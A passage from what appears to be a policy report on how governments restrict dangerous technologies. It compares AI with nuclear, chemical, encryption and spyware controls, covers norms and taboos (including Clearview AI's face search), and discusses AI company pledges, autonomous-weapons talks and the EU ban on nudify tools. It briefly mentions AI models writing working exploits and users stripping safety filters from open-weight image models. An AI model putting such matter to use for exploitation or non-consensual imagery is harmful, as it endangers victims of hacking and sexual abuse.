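Three treaties look like counterexamples. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons, but British analysts had already judged that these had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The treaty had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union later ran a secret programme employing tens of thousands of people. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit after the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting them there. The Anti-Ballistic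 Missile Treaty limited missile defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once they began to look practical.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a harder case because Russia and the United States gave up enormous stockpiles and let foreign inspectors watch the destruction. Emery-Xu and colleagues list the convention as a precedent for international verification, yet also write that history offers no clear precedent for verified limits on major powers. Both statements can be true only if chemical weapons had a substitute. They probably did, because both countries had nuclear weapons and increasingly accurate conventional ones, and modern armies can protect their soldiers against gas. The United States and the Soviet Union also had substitutes for the ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, all of which they destroyed under a 1987 treaty, because both kept similar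 missiles on ships and aircraft.

The argument therefore still stands, but it is difficult to refute, because almost any weapon that a country has given up can be made to look replaceable afterwards. Assessments from the time, like the British one, are better evidence than a historian's later judgement, but they exist for few cases. The present trend is at least consistent with the argument. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, with about 130 more available for military use than a year earlier. According to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that publishes the estimates, states are relying more on nuclear weapons after decades of trying to reduce their role.

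However, the argument concerns what powerful countries will give up themselves, and they are far more willing to deny technology to others. Emery-Xu and colleagues think agreements to stop a technology from spreading are easier to reach because they protect the lead of the countries that already have it. A government could keep an AI system that finds software flaws while working hard to stop everyone else from getting it.

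### Encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States classed it as a munition in 1954, so exporting it required a licence, as exporting tanks and missiles did. This was manageable while the customers were mostly armies and diplomats, but from the 1960s banks and other companies needed encryption too. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let two strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. Other researchers soon published a practical system based on it, and from then on a competent programmer anywhere could write strong encryption software.

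By the early 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to test them all. A 128-bit key, which American customers could buy at home, has about 300 million billion billion times as many possible values. In 1995 a French computer scientist broke a 40-bit key from the exported version of the Netscape web browser in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers. Foreign customers could see that the version sold to them was less secure.

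Publication weakened the controls further. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, since the export rules did not cover books, and people in other countries could scan the pages and rebuild the software. Foreign companies also began selling encryption, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. By then the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from many people.

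In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the police decode them with a court order. Technology companies and civil liberties groups objected, few customers wanted it, and the government gave it up within three years. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government, and in 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code was a form of speech. An appeals court took a similar view in another case in 2000. The Supreme Court has never settled the question, so it is still unclear how far the government could go in forbidding people to publish an AI model.

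The US government moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and lifted most of the remaining restrictions in January 2000. Companies could then sell ordinary retail products to almost any country after a single review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. Exports to countries under embargo remained prohibited.

For some years the controls kept strong encryption out of many popular products. This presumably helped American intelligence agencies, although they have never published evidence of how much. The controls also did lasting damage to security. Many websites still supported the weak export keys long after the law had changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick browsers into using them.

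### Spyware and exploits

Spyware is software that secretly reads the messages on a phone or turns on its microphone. To install it without the owner's help, a vendor needs exploits for flaws the phone's maker has not yet fixed. Some vendors find these themselves, and others buy them from independent researchers or brokers. The main customers are police forces and intelligence agencies, which use spyware against terrorists and criminals, often legally. Some also use it against journalists and opposition politicians.

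Governments first tried to restrict spyware through export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, added equipment and software for operating "intrusion software" to its list. Security researchers protested that the American version of the rule, drafted in 2015, would require them to get a licence before telling a foreign company about a flaw in its product. In 2017 the members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The United States did not bring its own rule into force until 2022.

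Export licensing blocks only the sales that the issuing government is willing to refuse. NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, sold to foreign governments with the approval of the Israeli defence ministry. Researchers and journalists later found traces of Pegasus on the phones of reporters, lawyers and activists in many countries. The licensing system had worked as designed, but the Israeli government had been willing to approve those customers.

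In November 2021 the United States placed NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, on a trade blacklist called the Entity List, which made it very difficult for them to buy American technology. NSO was soon struggling to pay its debts. Israel also cut the list of countries where its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. In 2023 President Biden barred American agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had misused. In 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on people behind Intellexa, a group of companies that sells a rival product called Predator. These measures hurt the companies they named but had less effect on the trade as a whole, because customers could buy from other vendors and the people who had built one company could start another.

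In February 2024 Britain and France began a broader effort, the Pall Mall Process, in which governments, technology companies and campaigners try to agree on how states should buy, use and regulate commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than twenty governments backed a code of practice that asks them to license exports carefully, set clear rules for their own agencies and avoid irresponsible vendors. The code is voluntary, and Israel was not among the original supporters. It may still prove useful, because governments are the vendors' main customers and could change the market by refusing to buy from the worst of them.

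Counts of the spyware trade show no sign that it is shrinking. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, identified 435 companies, investors and individuals connected with spyware in 42 countries in 2024, and 561 in 46 countries a year later. Some of the increase came from better research, so the trade may not have grown by that much. The Council also found that American investors had become the largest group of backers, even as their government was punishing some of the vendors.

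The prices that brokers advertise for ways of breaking into phones have risen steeply. Zerodium offered $1 million in 2015 for a way of taking over an iPhone remotely, and $2 million in 2019 for one that required no action by the owner. In 2024 a competitor, Crowdfense, advertised $5 million to $7 million. Nobody knows how many sellers received these prices. Restrictions could have caused the rise, but so could the large improvements that Apple and Google made to the security of their phones. Better security seems the likelier cause, because most of the customers are governments that no sanction prevents from buying.

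American policy had become less consistent by the start of 2026. NSO was still on the blacklist, but American investors had bought the company. In August 2025 the US immigration service revived a contract with Paragon, another vendor founded in Israel, and in December the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa. Google's researchers reported the same month that Intellexa was still using new exploits despite the sanctions. AI could now change the supply of exploits much faster than governments have agreed on rules. Many models wrote working exploits in Forescout's tests, but none of the tasks was as hard as a silent attack on a modern iPhone, so AI may take longer to affect the most expensive part of the trade.

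### How the four cases compare with AI

| Trade | What the buyer needed | Suppliers | How visible a breach was | Legitimate demand | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear equipment | Rare materials, large plants, expertise | Few at first, more as industry spread | High for plants, low for small parts and files | Moderate, mostly for power | Nine nuclear-armed states; the Khan network sold to at least three countries |
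| Chemical weapons | Common ingredients and skilled chemists | Many for ingredients, few for finished weapons | High for arsenals, low for a few grams | Very low for weapons, high for ingredients | Declared stockpiles destroyed; some states still used poison |
| Encryption | Software anyone could copy | Many, in dozens of countries | Low | Very high | Controls delayed its spread, then mostly ended |
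| Spyware and exploits | Scarce exploits and regular updates | Dozens of vendors, many more brokers and investors | Low until someone examines a victim's phone | High among governments | Some vendors suffered; the trade continued |

AI shares features with all four technologies. Training a leading model resembles enriching uranium because it requires expensive equipment from a few suppliers and large buildings that satellites can see. This is one reason the United States controls exports of AI chips. The resemblance ends once training is finished, because a model can then be copied as easily as one of Khan's design files, while every new bomb requires more uranium. Allison and Herzog also warn that AI may weaken nuclear controls by supplying expertise that once took years to acquire.

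Open-weight models are much closer to encryption. People can copy them for free, companies in several countries produce them, and millions of users have good reasons to want them. But a good encryption method remains good for decades, while a model that was impressive a year ago may be far behind the latest one. A government that cannot stop people using old models may therefore still be able to keep the newest away from them for a time.

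Help with designing toxins or pathogens fits the chemical case better, because suppliers of materials can still refuse to sell to an attacker whom the model has helped. Most of what makes a model useful for this is ordinary knowledge of chemistry and biology, which is in great demand. The Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with a similar problem by regulating chemicals according to how much peaceful use they had, and governments could treat AI capabilities the same way. But nobody can measure how dangerous a model is as reliably as inspectors can weigh a drum of chemicals.

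The market for finding and exploiting software flaws resembles the spyware trade and often overlaps with it. Victims may not notice an attack for months, and the governments that write the rules also want the product. An AI developer that hosts its model can close a customer's account at any time, an advantage the Nuclear Suppliers Group never had, because a centrifuge's maker loses control of it once it leaves the factory. Spyware vendors have some of this power too, since customers need updates as phone makers fix flaws, but vendors have often chosen to keep the income instead of cutting customers off.

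It seems plausible that restrictions work when the good is physical, the suppliers are few and legitimate demand is weak, but four cases cannot prove it. Even if each of the four features in the table could only be high or low, there would be sixteen combinations, and the table covers at most four. The features also tend to occur together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. And these cases are well known partly because something went wrong. If governments suppressed a trade before it properly began, it would have left few smugglers, court cases or victims to study.

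## Norms and taboos that keep sellers and buyers out

Selling heroin and killing for hire both carry long prison sentences in the United States, but heroin is easy to buy, while contract killings are too rare to appear in the national crime statistics. Alvin Roth, a Stanford economist who won the 2012 Nobel prize for his work on market design, uses this contrast to explain why some bans work and others fail. In *Some major themes in Moral Economics*, a summary of his latest book, Roth (2026) imagines asking an acquaintance where to buy heroin. The acquaintance would be surprised but would not call the police, who would have more urgent things to do. If he asked where to hire a killer, the acquaintance might well call the police, and they would steer Roth to a bar where an undercover detective was waiting to take the job.

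Almost everyone a buyer might approach about a contract killing helps enforce the ban by refusing to deal and reporting the request. Buyers can't ask around and sellers can't advertise, so the two rarely meet. The police get much less help with heroin, because residents of some neighbourhoods ignore the trade. In Becker and colleagues' terms, public disapproval raises the full price of the good.

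Drug dealing and contract killing differ in ways other than public attitudes, so the comparison is not a clean test. SIEPR's *Sex, drugs & surrogacy*, an account of the book from Roth's institute at Stanford, puts more weight on demand, since drug users will find ways to get their fix. A murder also leaves a body and relatives who want an arrest. A dealer can build a reputation by serving the same customers every week, which a hired killer can hardly do. Roth claims only that public attitudes explain at least some of the difference.

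### When the public does not share the objection

Roth (2007) argued in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* that repugnance can limit a market as firmly as technology does. Roth calls a transaction repugnant if the participants want it and other people want to stop it, even though those people would struggle to show that it harms them. In 1998, for example, Californians voted 60 to 40 per cent to ban the sale of horsemeat for human consumption, while apparently leaving pet food containing horsemeat legal.

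Laws of this kind don't always reflect what most people think. Roth and Wang (2020), in *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets*, surveyed 2,225 people in Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States about three transactions. Each involved Maria, a married woman in the Philippines, and someone from a richer country. In one, she carried a child for a couple who wanted to avoid pregnancy for career reasons. In another, she worked as a prostitute. In the third, she gave a kidney to a foreign patient whose wife gave one to Maria's husband.

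At least three-quarters of respondents in every country would allow the kidney exchange, although German law essentially forbids it. Smaller majorities would allow the surrogacy arrangement, even in Germany and Spain, where it is illegal. Germany was the only country where a clear majority supported legal prostitution. In the United States, 83 per cent of people who supported the kidney exchange felt strongly about their view, compared with 61 per cent of those who opposed it. Roth and Wang suspect that such bans owe more to professional or religious groups with influence over legislators than to public opinion, and they expect people to get around the bans increasingly often.

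Support for each transaction was 11 to 19 percentage points higher where that transaction was legal, after allowing for age, income and religion. The survey can't establish whether opinion shaped the law or the reverse. It also relied on online panels, and half of the Filipino respondents were under 25. More importantly for Roth's theory, nobody asked respondents whether they would report a neighbour, so the link between disapproving of a trade and helping to suppress it remains largely an inference.

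It is also hard to predict what people will find repugnant. In 2003 the US government dropped a planned market for bets on terrorist events after senators denounced it, while similar markets on other current events thrived (Roth 2007). Attitudes can reverse, too. People once widely considered lending at interest repugnant, but not selling oneself into years of servitude.

The public is likely to help enforce bans on some AI capabilities, as it does the ban on contract killing. Most people would probably report an acquaintance who wanted to start an epidemic. Few would report one who wanted to find software flaws, because many people do that for a living. But people who use AI also need help from fewer people who could object. Someone who needs a chemist must persuade one, and each chemist he approaches may refuse or go to the police, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't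 have to ask anybody. With hosted access, the people who could object are the developer's staff, so the norms inside a few companies matter more than those of the general public.

### How a taboo forms and holds

A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it, whatever they might gain. The best-studied example is the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that it did not exist in 1945, when American leaders saw the atomic bomb largely as a more powerful way to bomb Japanese cities, which they were already doing. Over the next two decades, peace campaigners and governments without nuclear weapons built up the taboo, with help from Soviet propaganda. President Eisenhower's administration found it inconvenient and tried to weaken it. In 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons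 on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet".

Tannenwald finds that American officials ruled out nuclear weapons in Vietnam partly because they thought using them would be wrong, or that the world would not forgive it. Fear of retaliation, the obvious alternative explanation, accounts well for the absence of a nuclear war between the superpowers, but less well for Vietnam, where the United States lost to an enemy with no nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out how simple the rule against using nuclear weapons was. Everyone can tell whether a country has used one, whereas a rule that allowed small ones would have led to arguments over what counted as small.

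The taboo on chemical weapons had a less promising start. Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) traces it to an 1899 declaration in which governments promised not to fire shells meant to spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had a useful gas shell at the time. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and argued that the declaration covered only shells. The other major powers soon used gas too. After the war, governments closed the loophole with the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibited the use of poison gas by any means of delivery. European armies kept large stocks in the Second World War but did not use them against each other on the battlefield.

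Price attributes much of the strength of the chemical weapons taboo to the rule's simplicity and to a much older revulsion at poison. Fear of retaliation clearly mattered too, because Italy and Japan used gas against Ethiopians and Chinese troops who couldn't respond in kind. The taboo survived these violations, and the Chemical Weapons Convention eventually added inspections. A taboo can outlast violations if other countries still treat them as unacceptable.

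Survey experiments have cast doubt on how strong the nuclear taboo is. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria. When conventional and nuclear strikes were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino found that most Americans would approve of a nuclear attack that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians if it saved the lives of 20,000 American soldiers.

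Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery replied in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) that the answers depend on the questions. They repeated the Iran experiment and found less support for the attack among people first prompted to think about the ethics or law of bombing civilians. Another objection is that the public doesn't decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Reid Pauly (2018) studied the records of Cold War games in which American officials and strategists acted out international crises, and found the players very reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

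Both sides may be right. The experiments are good evidence that most Americans don't regard nuclear use as unthinkable, but the taboo may depend on a few officials who do. That would offer some hope for a similar norm in AI, since a few executives control the most capable models. But a few changes of personnel could end such a norm.

### Face search and Clearview AI

For several years, the large American technology companies observed a norm against selling face search, which identifies a stranger from a photograph. Google could do it by 2011. In KUNC's *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* (2023), New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill recalls that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt called it the one technology the company had built and decided to hold back. Facebook also kept similar tools to itself, according to Fast Company Middle East. In Live Science's *I'd never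 seen such an audacious attack on anonymity before*, Hill describes a federal workshop where industry representatives, officials and privacy advocates tried to set rules for facial recognition. The only thing they all agreed on was that nobody should release an app for identifying strangers.

Clearview AI, a small New York company, launched a face search engine in 2017. *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, describes how it works. Clearview copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and uses AI to convert each face into numbers that describe its geometry. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person and receives other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, political views or religion. Early customers included private companies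 that wanted to identify people in security camera footage. The plaintiffs also say that Clearview gave access to political allies, including members of Congress.

Few people outside law enforcement had heard of Clearview until Hill wrote about it in January 2020. By then it claimed to have collected more than three billion images. In *Your Face Is Not Your Own*, Hill (2021) describes an immense backlash, in which Facebook, Google and other companies sent letters demanding that Clearview stop. Clearview was not the first to sell such a service. Boykis pointed out in the newsletter *Normcore Tech* that a Russian company had been searching social network photos for years.

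The large companies may have been protecting themselves as much as the public. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over a feature that only suggested the names of people in users' photos. A start-up with few assets and no famous brand had much less to lose, so it was the kind of seller most likely to break the norm.

In 2022 Clearview settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union under an Illinois law that requires consent for the use of people's biometric data. A court order now bars the company from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with that law. Clearview stopped getting investors' money and government contracts during a separate class action, according to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. It could not afford a large payment, so it offered the plaintiffs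 the equivalent of a 23 per cent stake in the company, which Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action, UK fine* valued at about $51.75 million. In July 2026 the appeals court threw out that settlement because nobody had separately represented the people who would receive least. The court did not object to Clearview carrying on with its business.

Foreign penalties have been slower to take effect. In 2022 Britain's privacy regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that British law did not apply, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in 2025. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* reports that Clearview was still appealing in autumn 2026 and told the court that the deletion order would put it out of business. The Dutch regulator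 fined it €30.5 million. In *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article from June 2026, Vlačihová treats the case as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing privacy rights and judges that the test is going badly.

Clearview now claims to hold more than 100 billion images. Its lawyer told the British court that 190 of its 236 clients are police, federal investigative or military bodies, and that the others also work in law enforcement or national security. A county near Austin approved a $17,100 contract in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Houston-area police withdraw proposed $288K Clearview AI facial recognition contract*, while US immigration authorities awarded one worth $9.2 million in 2025. The US tax service's criminal investigators bought a $63,000 subscription less than two years after telling auditors they had no plans to use facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's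 *IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal*. Clearview has also built a prototype that Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, describes as a way to automate research into a person's background and associates.

The penalties turned an almost unrestricted business into one that sells to governments, which now have a reason to keep it in business. The wider market remains open. PimEyes, a rival service, sells subscriptions to the public and asks customers to search only for their own faces. In 2024 two Harvard students connected it to camera glasses and identified strangers on the street, roughly what the people at Hill's workshop had wanted to prevent.

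### Promises by AI companies

AI companies have also made public promises about what they will not build or sell. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Later that year it withdrew from the competition for a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But the Pentagon found other suppliers, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work on Maven.

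Google removed its list of forbidden AI uses in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead it. They argued that democracies should win and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to support national security. Google had kept its promise to avoid those uses for nearly seven years and faced no obvious penalty for dropping it.

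In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported in February that the company had dropped this pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, but it would publish safety plans and reports on its models' risks. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace.

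That argument is reasonable for a single company, but it applies to every company that isn't far ahead. If they all accept it, none of them will pause, even if each would prefer that they all did. For promises of this kind to work, companies need some assurance that their competitors will keep them too.

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including several Nobel laureates and some employees of leading AI companies, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Global Call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, and gave examples such as launching nuclear weapons and impersonating people. It left the exact list to governments, which had not agreed on one by early October 2026.

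On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. It also deals more with how companies supervise themselves than with what they may sell. If the auditors publish their findings, outsiders would have a better chance of noticing a broken promise.

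### The talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running attempt to turn a norm about AI into a treaty concerns weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The draft under discussion would prohibit systems that cannot comply with the laws of war and would regulate the rest. Most countries want binding rules, and the UN Secretary-General asked for a treaty by 2026. In November 2025, 156 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution to advance this work, and five voted against it, including the United States and Russia.

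Those two votes matter more than the total because the talks work by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. The expert group held its last scheduled session in early September 2026 and was due to report to a review conference in November. At the start of October there was still no treaty, and members disagreed about whether the conference should open formal negotiations.

The same forum succeeded in 1995, when its members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already advertising one for export, but no army has fielded such weapons on any scale since. The rule was clear, and few generals thought they would lose much by accepting it. Autonomous weapons, however, are useful in battle, and drones that can steer themselves in the final seconds of an attack are already in use in Ukraine. The line between permitted and banned weapons is also hard to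 draw. A drone that needs a soldier's permission to attack looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other.

Supporters could leave the consensus forum and write a treaty among themselves, as governments did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That treaty greatly reduced the trade in landmines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But governments can abandon even a clear rule they have kept for decades when they feel threatened. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

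### Why some norms last

The norms that lasted longest drew lines that were easy to recognise. Any use of a nuclear weapon breaks the norm against them, and after 1925 the same was true of poison gas. Germany could make its excuse about cylinders because the wording of the earlier ban left room for argument. Anthropic's original promise depended on whether its own safeguards were adequate, which was a matter of judgement, and the company had an obvious interest in one answer.

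Breaches of a norm also have to be detectable. The world would know about a nuclear explosion within hours, but Clearview had customers for over two years before the public heard of it. An AI developer could quietly sell a dangerous capability to one client for just as long. This is the strongest argument for letting independent testers examine models and publish the results.

Finally, the first seller to break the norm must lose more than it gains. Clearview lost investors, most of its potential customers and its founder as chief executive. But the penalties came after it had built its database, and by then the police wanted to keep using the database. Punishment is likely to work better before a product has influential customers. Large companies are easier to deter because they have more to lose, but they may stop holding back once a smaller rival has taken the risk first.

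These features probably help, but there are too few cases to tell how much each one matters. They may also be partly the result of a strong norm, since people look harder for breaches of rules they care about. If they are a fair guide, a norm against tools that make sexual images of real people has a good chance of working, because it is clear what the norm forbids, victims often find the pictures, and several governments have backed it with law. A norm against selling help with software flaws is much less likely to work, because it is unclear what should be forbidden, victims may never learn which tool the attacker used, and many respectable companies already sell such help.

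## Legal bans on AI products and uses

The first American and British laws against fake sexual images of real people punished those who published the images, but the software used to make them could still be sold. In December 2026 the European Union began applying a ban on the software as well.

### What a drafter has to settle

A legislature that wants to ban software for undressing people in photographs must first define it. If the law covers only products sold as undressing tools, sellers will evade it by calling them photo editors. A law covering every program that can draw a naked body would also ban medical software and most image generators.

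The law must also name who is responsible. One company may train the model, another build an app on it, a third sell the app and a fourth rent out the computers it runs on, before a customer uploads a photograph. The companies are easier to find than the customer, but they know less than he does about what he intends to do.

The drafter then has to decide whether and how liability depends on the seller's state of mind. A rule that punishes only sellers who intend the harm lets careless ones go free, and intent is hard to prove. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, can punish a company for an output it tried hard to prevent. A common compromise is to punish sellers who failed to take reasonable precautions.

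A ban needs exemptions for some people, such as doctors, detectives and testers who check whether a model's safeguards work. The penalty also has to deter sellers of very different sizes, because a fine that would ruin a student with a website is trivial for Google.

### The AI Act's prohibited practices

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists forbidden practices. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) describes eight bans that took effect in February 2025. Companies may not use AI to manipulate people through deceptive or subliminal techniques, or to exploit the weaknesses of children, old people or disabled people. Nobody may use AI to score people based on unrelated personal data, infer their politics or sexual orientation from their faces, or detect their emotions at work or in education. Police may not use it to predict crimes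 from personal characteristics alone, and may use cameras to identify people in public in real time only in exceptional cases, such as a terrorist threat. The Act also bans the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases.

Most of these bans depend on the setting. A company may be free to sell emotion-recognition software to a market researcher but not to a school, so a regulator has to find out how the customer uses it. The ban on collecting facial images is closer to a ban on a product, since it covers the way Clearview built its database. But Clearview has stayed in business despite several European privacy rulings, and another ban does not make it easier for European regulators to collect fines from a company in New York.

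A company that breaks one of these bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever figure is lower, so a seller with a turnover of €2 million risks a fine of at most €140,000. If regulators catch one such seller in ten each year, the expected fine is at most €14,000 a year, or 0.7 per cent of turnover. Regulators can also order a product off the market, which may worry a small seller more than the fine.

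Enforcement has been slow to start. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates its start to 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the first bans took effect. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, notes that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no regulator in December, fifteen months after the deadline, and that eleven countries had made only temporary appointments.

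### Products that can do far more than the forbidden thing

None of the eight bans dealt with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that an update to Grok's image-editing tools let users make sexual images of real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) puts the number of such images in the millions and reports that some showed minors. A ban on tools sold for undressing people in images would not have covered Grok, because it is a general-purpose product that most people use for other things.

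The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents national governments, added one in March 2026, and the European Parliament proposed its own version at the same time. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), forbids anyone to market, put into service or use an AI system that makes or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A companion clause covers child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

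The regulation deals with general-purpose products by setting different conditions for different people:

| Person | When the ban applies |
|---|---|
| Provider of a tool intended to make the forbidden material | In every case |
| Provider of any other tool | When the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical changes, and the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards |
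| User | When the user's purpose is to make the forbidden material |

Safeguards can include removing images from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and letting victims report abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. This standard rises as the technology improves, so a filter that satisfies a regulator in 2026 may be inadequate in 2028. A company may still sell a tool for making nude images of consenting adults if it has a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

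The exemptions are narrow and fairly precise. The ban on adult images does not cover cartoons, pictures of unidentifiable people, or edits that do not increase nudity, such as changing the background. Doctors may make anatomical images of a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency. Police and safety testers may generate child abuse material where national law allows it.

This scheme is harder to apply to open-weight models. Schwab and colleagues point out that a developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can generate sexual images of children. Users can later remove a safety filter, as they could with early Stable Diffusion, and it is unclear whether that would count as a significant technical change. If it does, a developer could comply by adding a filter that anyone can remove. If it does not, publishing a capable image model in Europe may be risky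 unless the developer has kept nude images out of its training data. The Commission is accepting comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

Sadia Berdaï, an official at Luxembourg's data protection authority, says the rules concern purpose and use, not the technology itself (Attack of the Fanboy, *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*, 2026). That is accurate for users and purpose-built tools, but the test for other products also covers their design, training and capabilities. In the same article, Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, objects that victims must show they are identifiable in an image before the ban protects them. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher, would go further and require whoever creates or shares an image to prove that the person in it consented.

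Responsibility for enforcement depends on the product. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms. Grok appears to fall into both categories. National regulators handle most independent undressing apps. The AI Office can inspect premises, copy records and demand access to a system, and it can charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to comply.

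European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, accepts that the harm is real but calls the ban rushed, because the Act already had a procedure for revising its list of prohibited practices. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) also complains that companies can still export AI systems that the EU prohibits at home.

### The trade in undressing tools

Nobody knows how large the trade is, because many sellers hide what they sell. The best figures come from app stores. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a group that monitors technology companies, searched Apple's and Google's stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested the apps it found on AI-generated pictures of clothed women. *AI “Nudify” apps are still slipping through Google and Apple’s app stores* (Arora, 2026) reports that the project identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store.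 Thirty-eight were in both stores, for a total of 64 different apps. The project estimated from data supplied by AppMagic, an analytics firm, that the apps had been downloaded more than 700 million times and had earned about $117 million.

A second search in April found 18 such apps on Apple's store and 20 on Google's. Business Today's *Banned but booming* (2026) reports that these apps had 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue combined. The two searches covered different sets of apps, so comparing their figures can't establish whether the trade grew. The figures probably overstate the size of the trade, because many of the apps can swap faces or generate pictures of any kind, and some customers never use them to undress anyone. The January apps earned only about 17 cents per download, so most users presumably paid nothing.

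Customers who pay need not spend much. Context's *Deepfake porn tools bypass safeguards to hide in Apple app store* (2024) reported that one app charged $39.99 for lifetime access to explicit images and another charged $150 a year. Apple takes 15 to 30 per cent of such payments. If both stores took that share of the $117 million, they would have earned about $18 million to $35 million from apps they prohibit.

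Many tools run on websites instead. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 undressing sites and found they together drew an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. It estimated they might be making up to $36 million a year.

### American and British law

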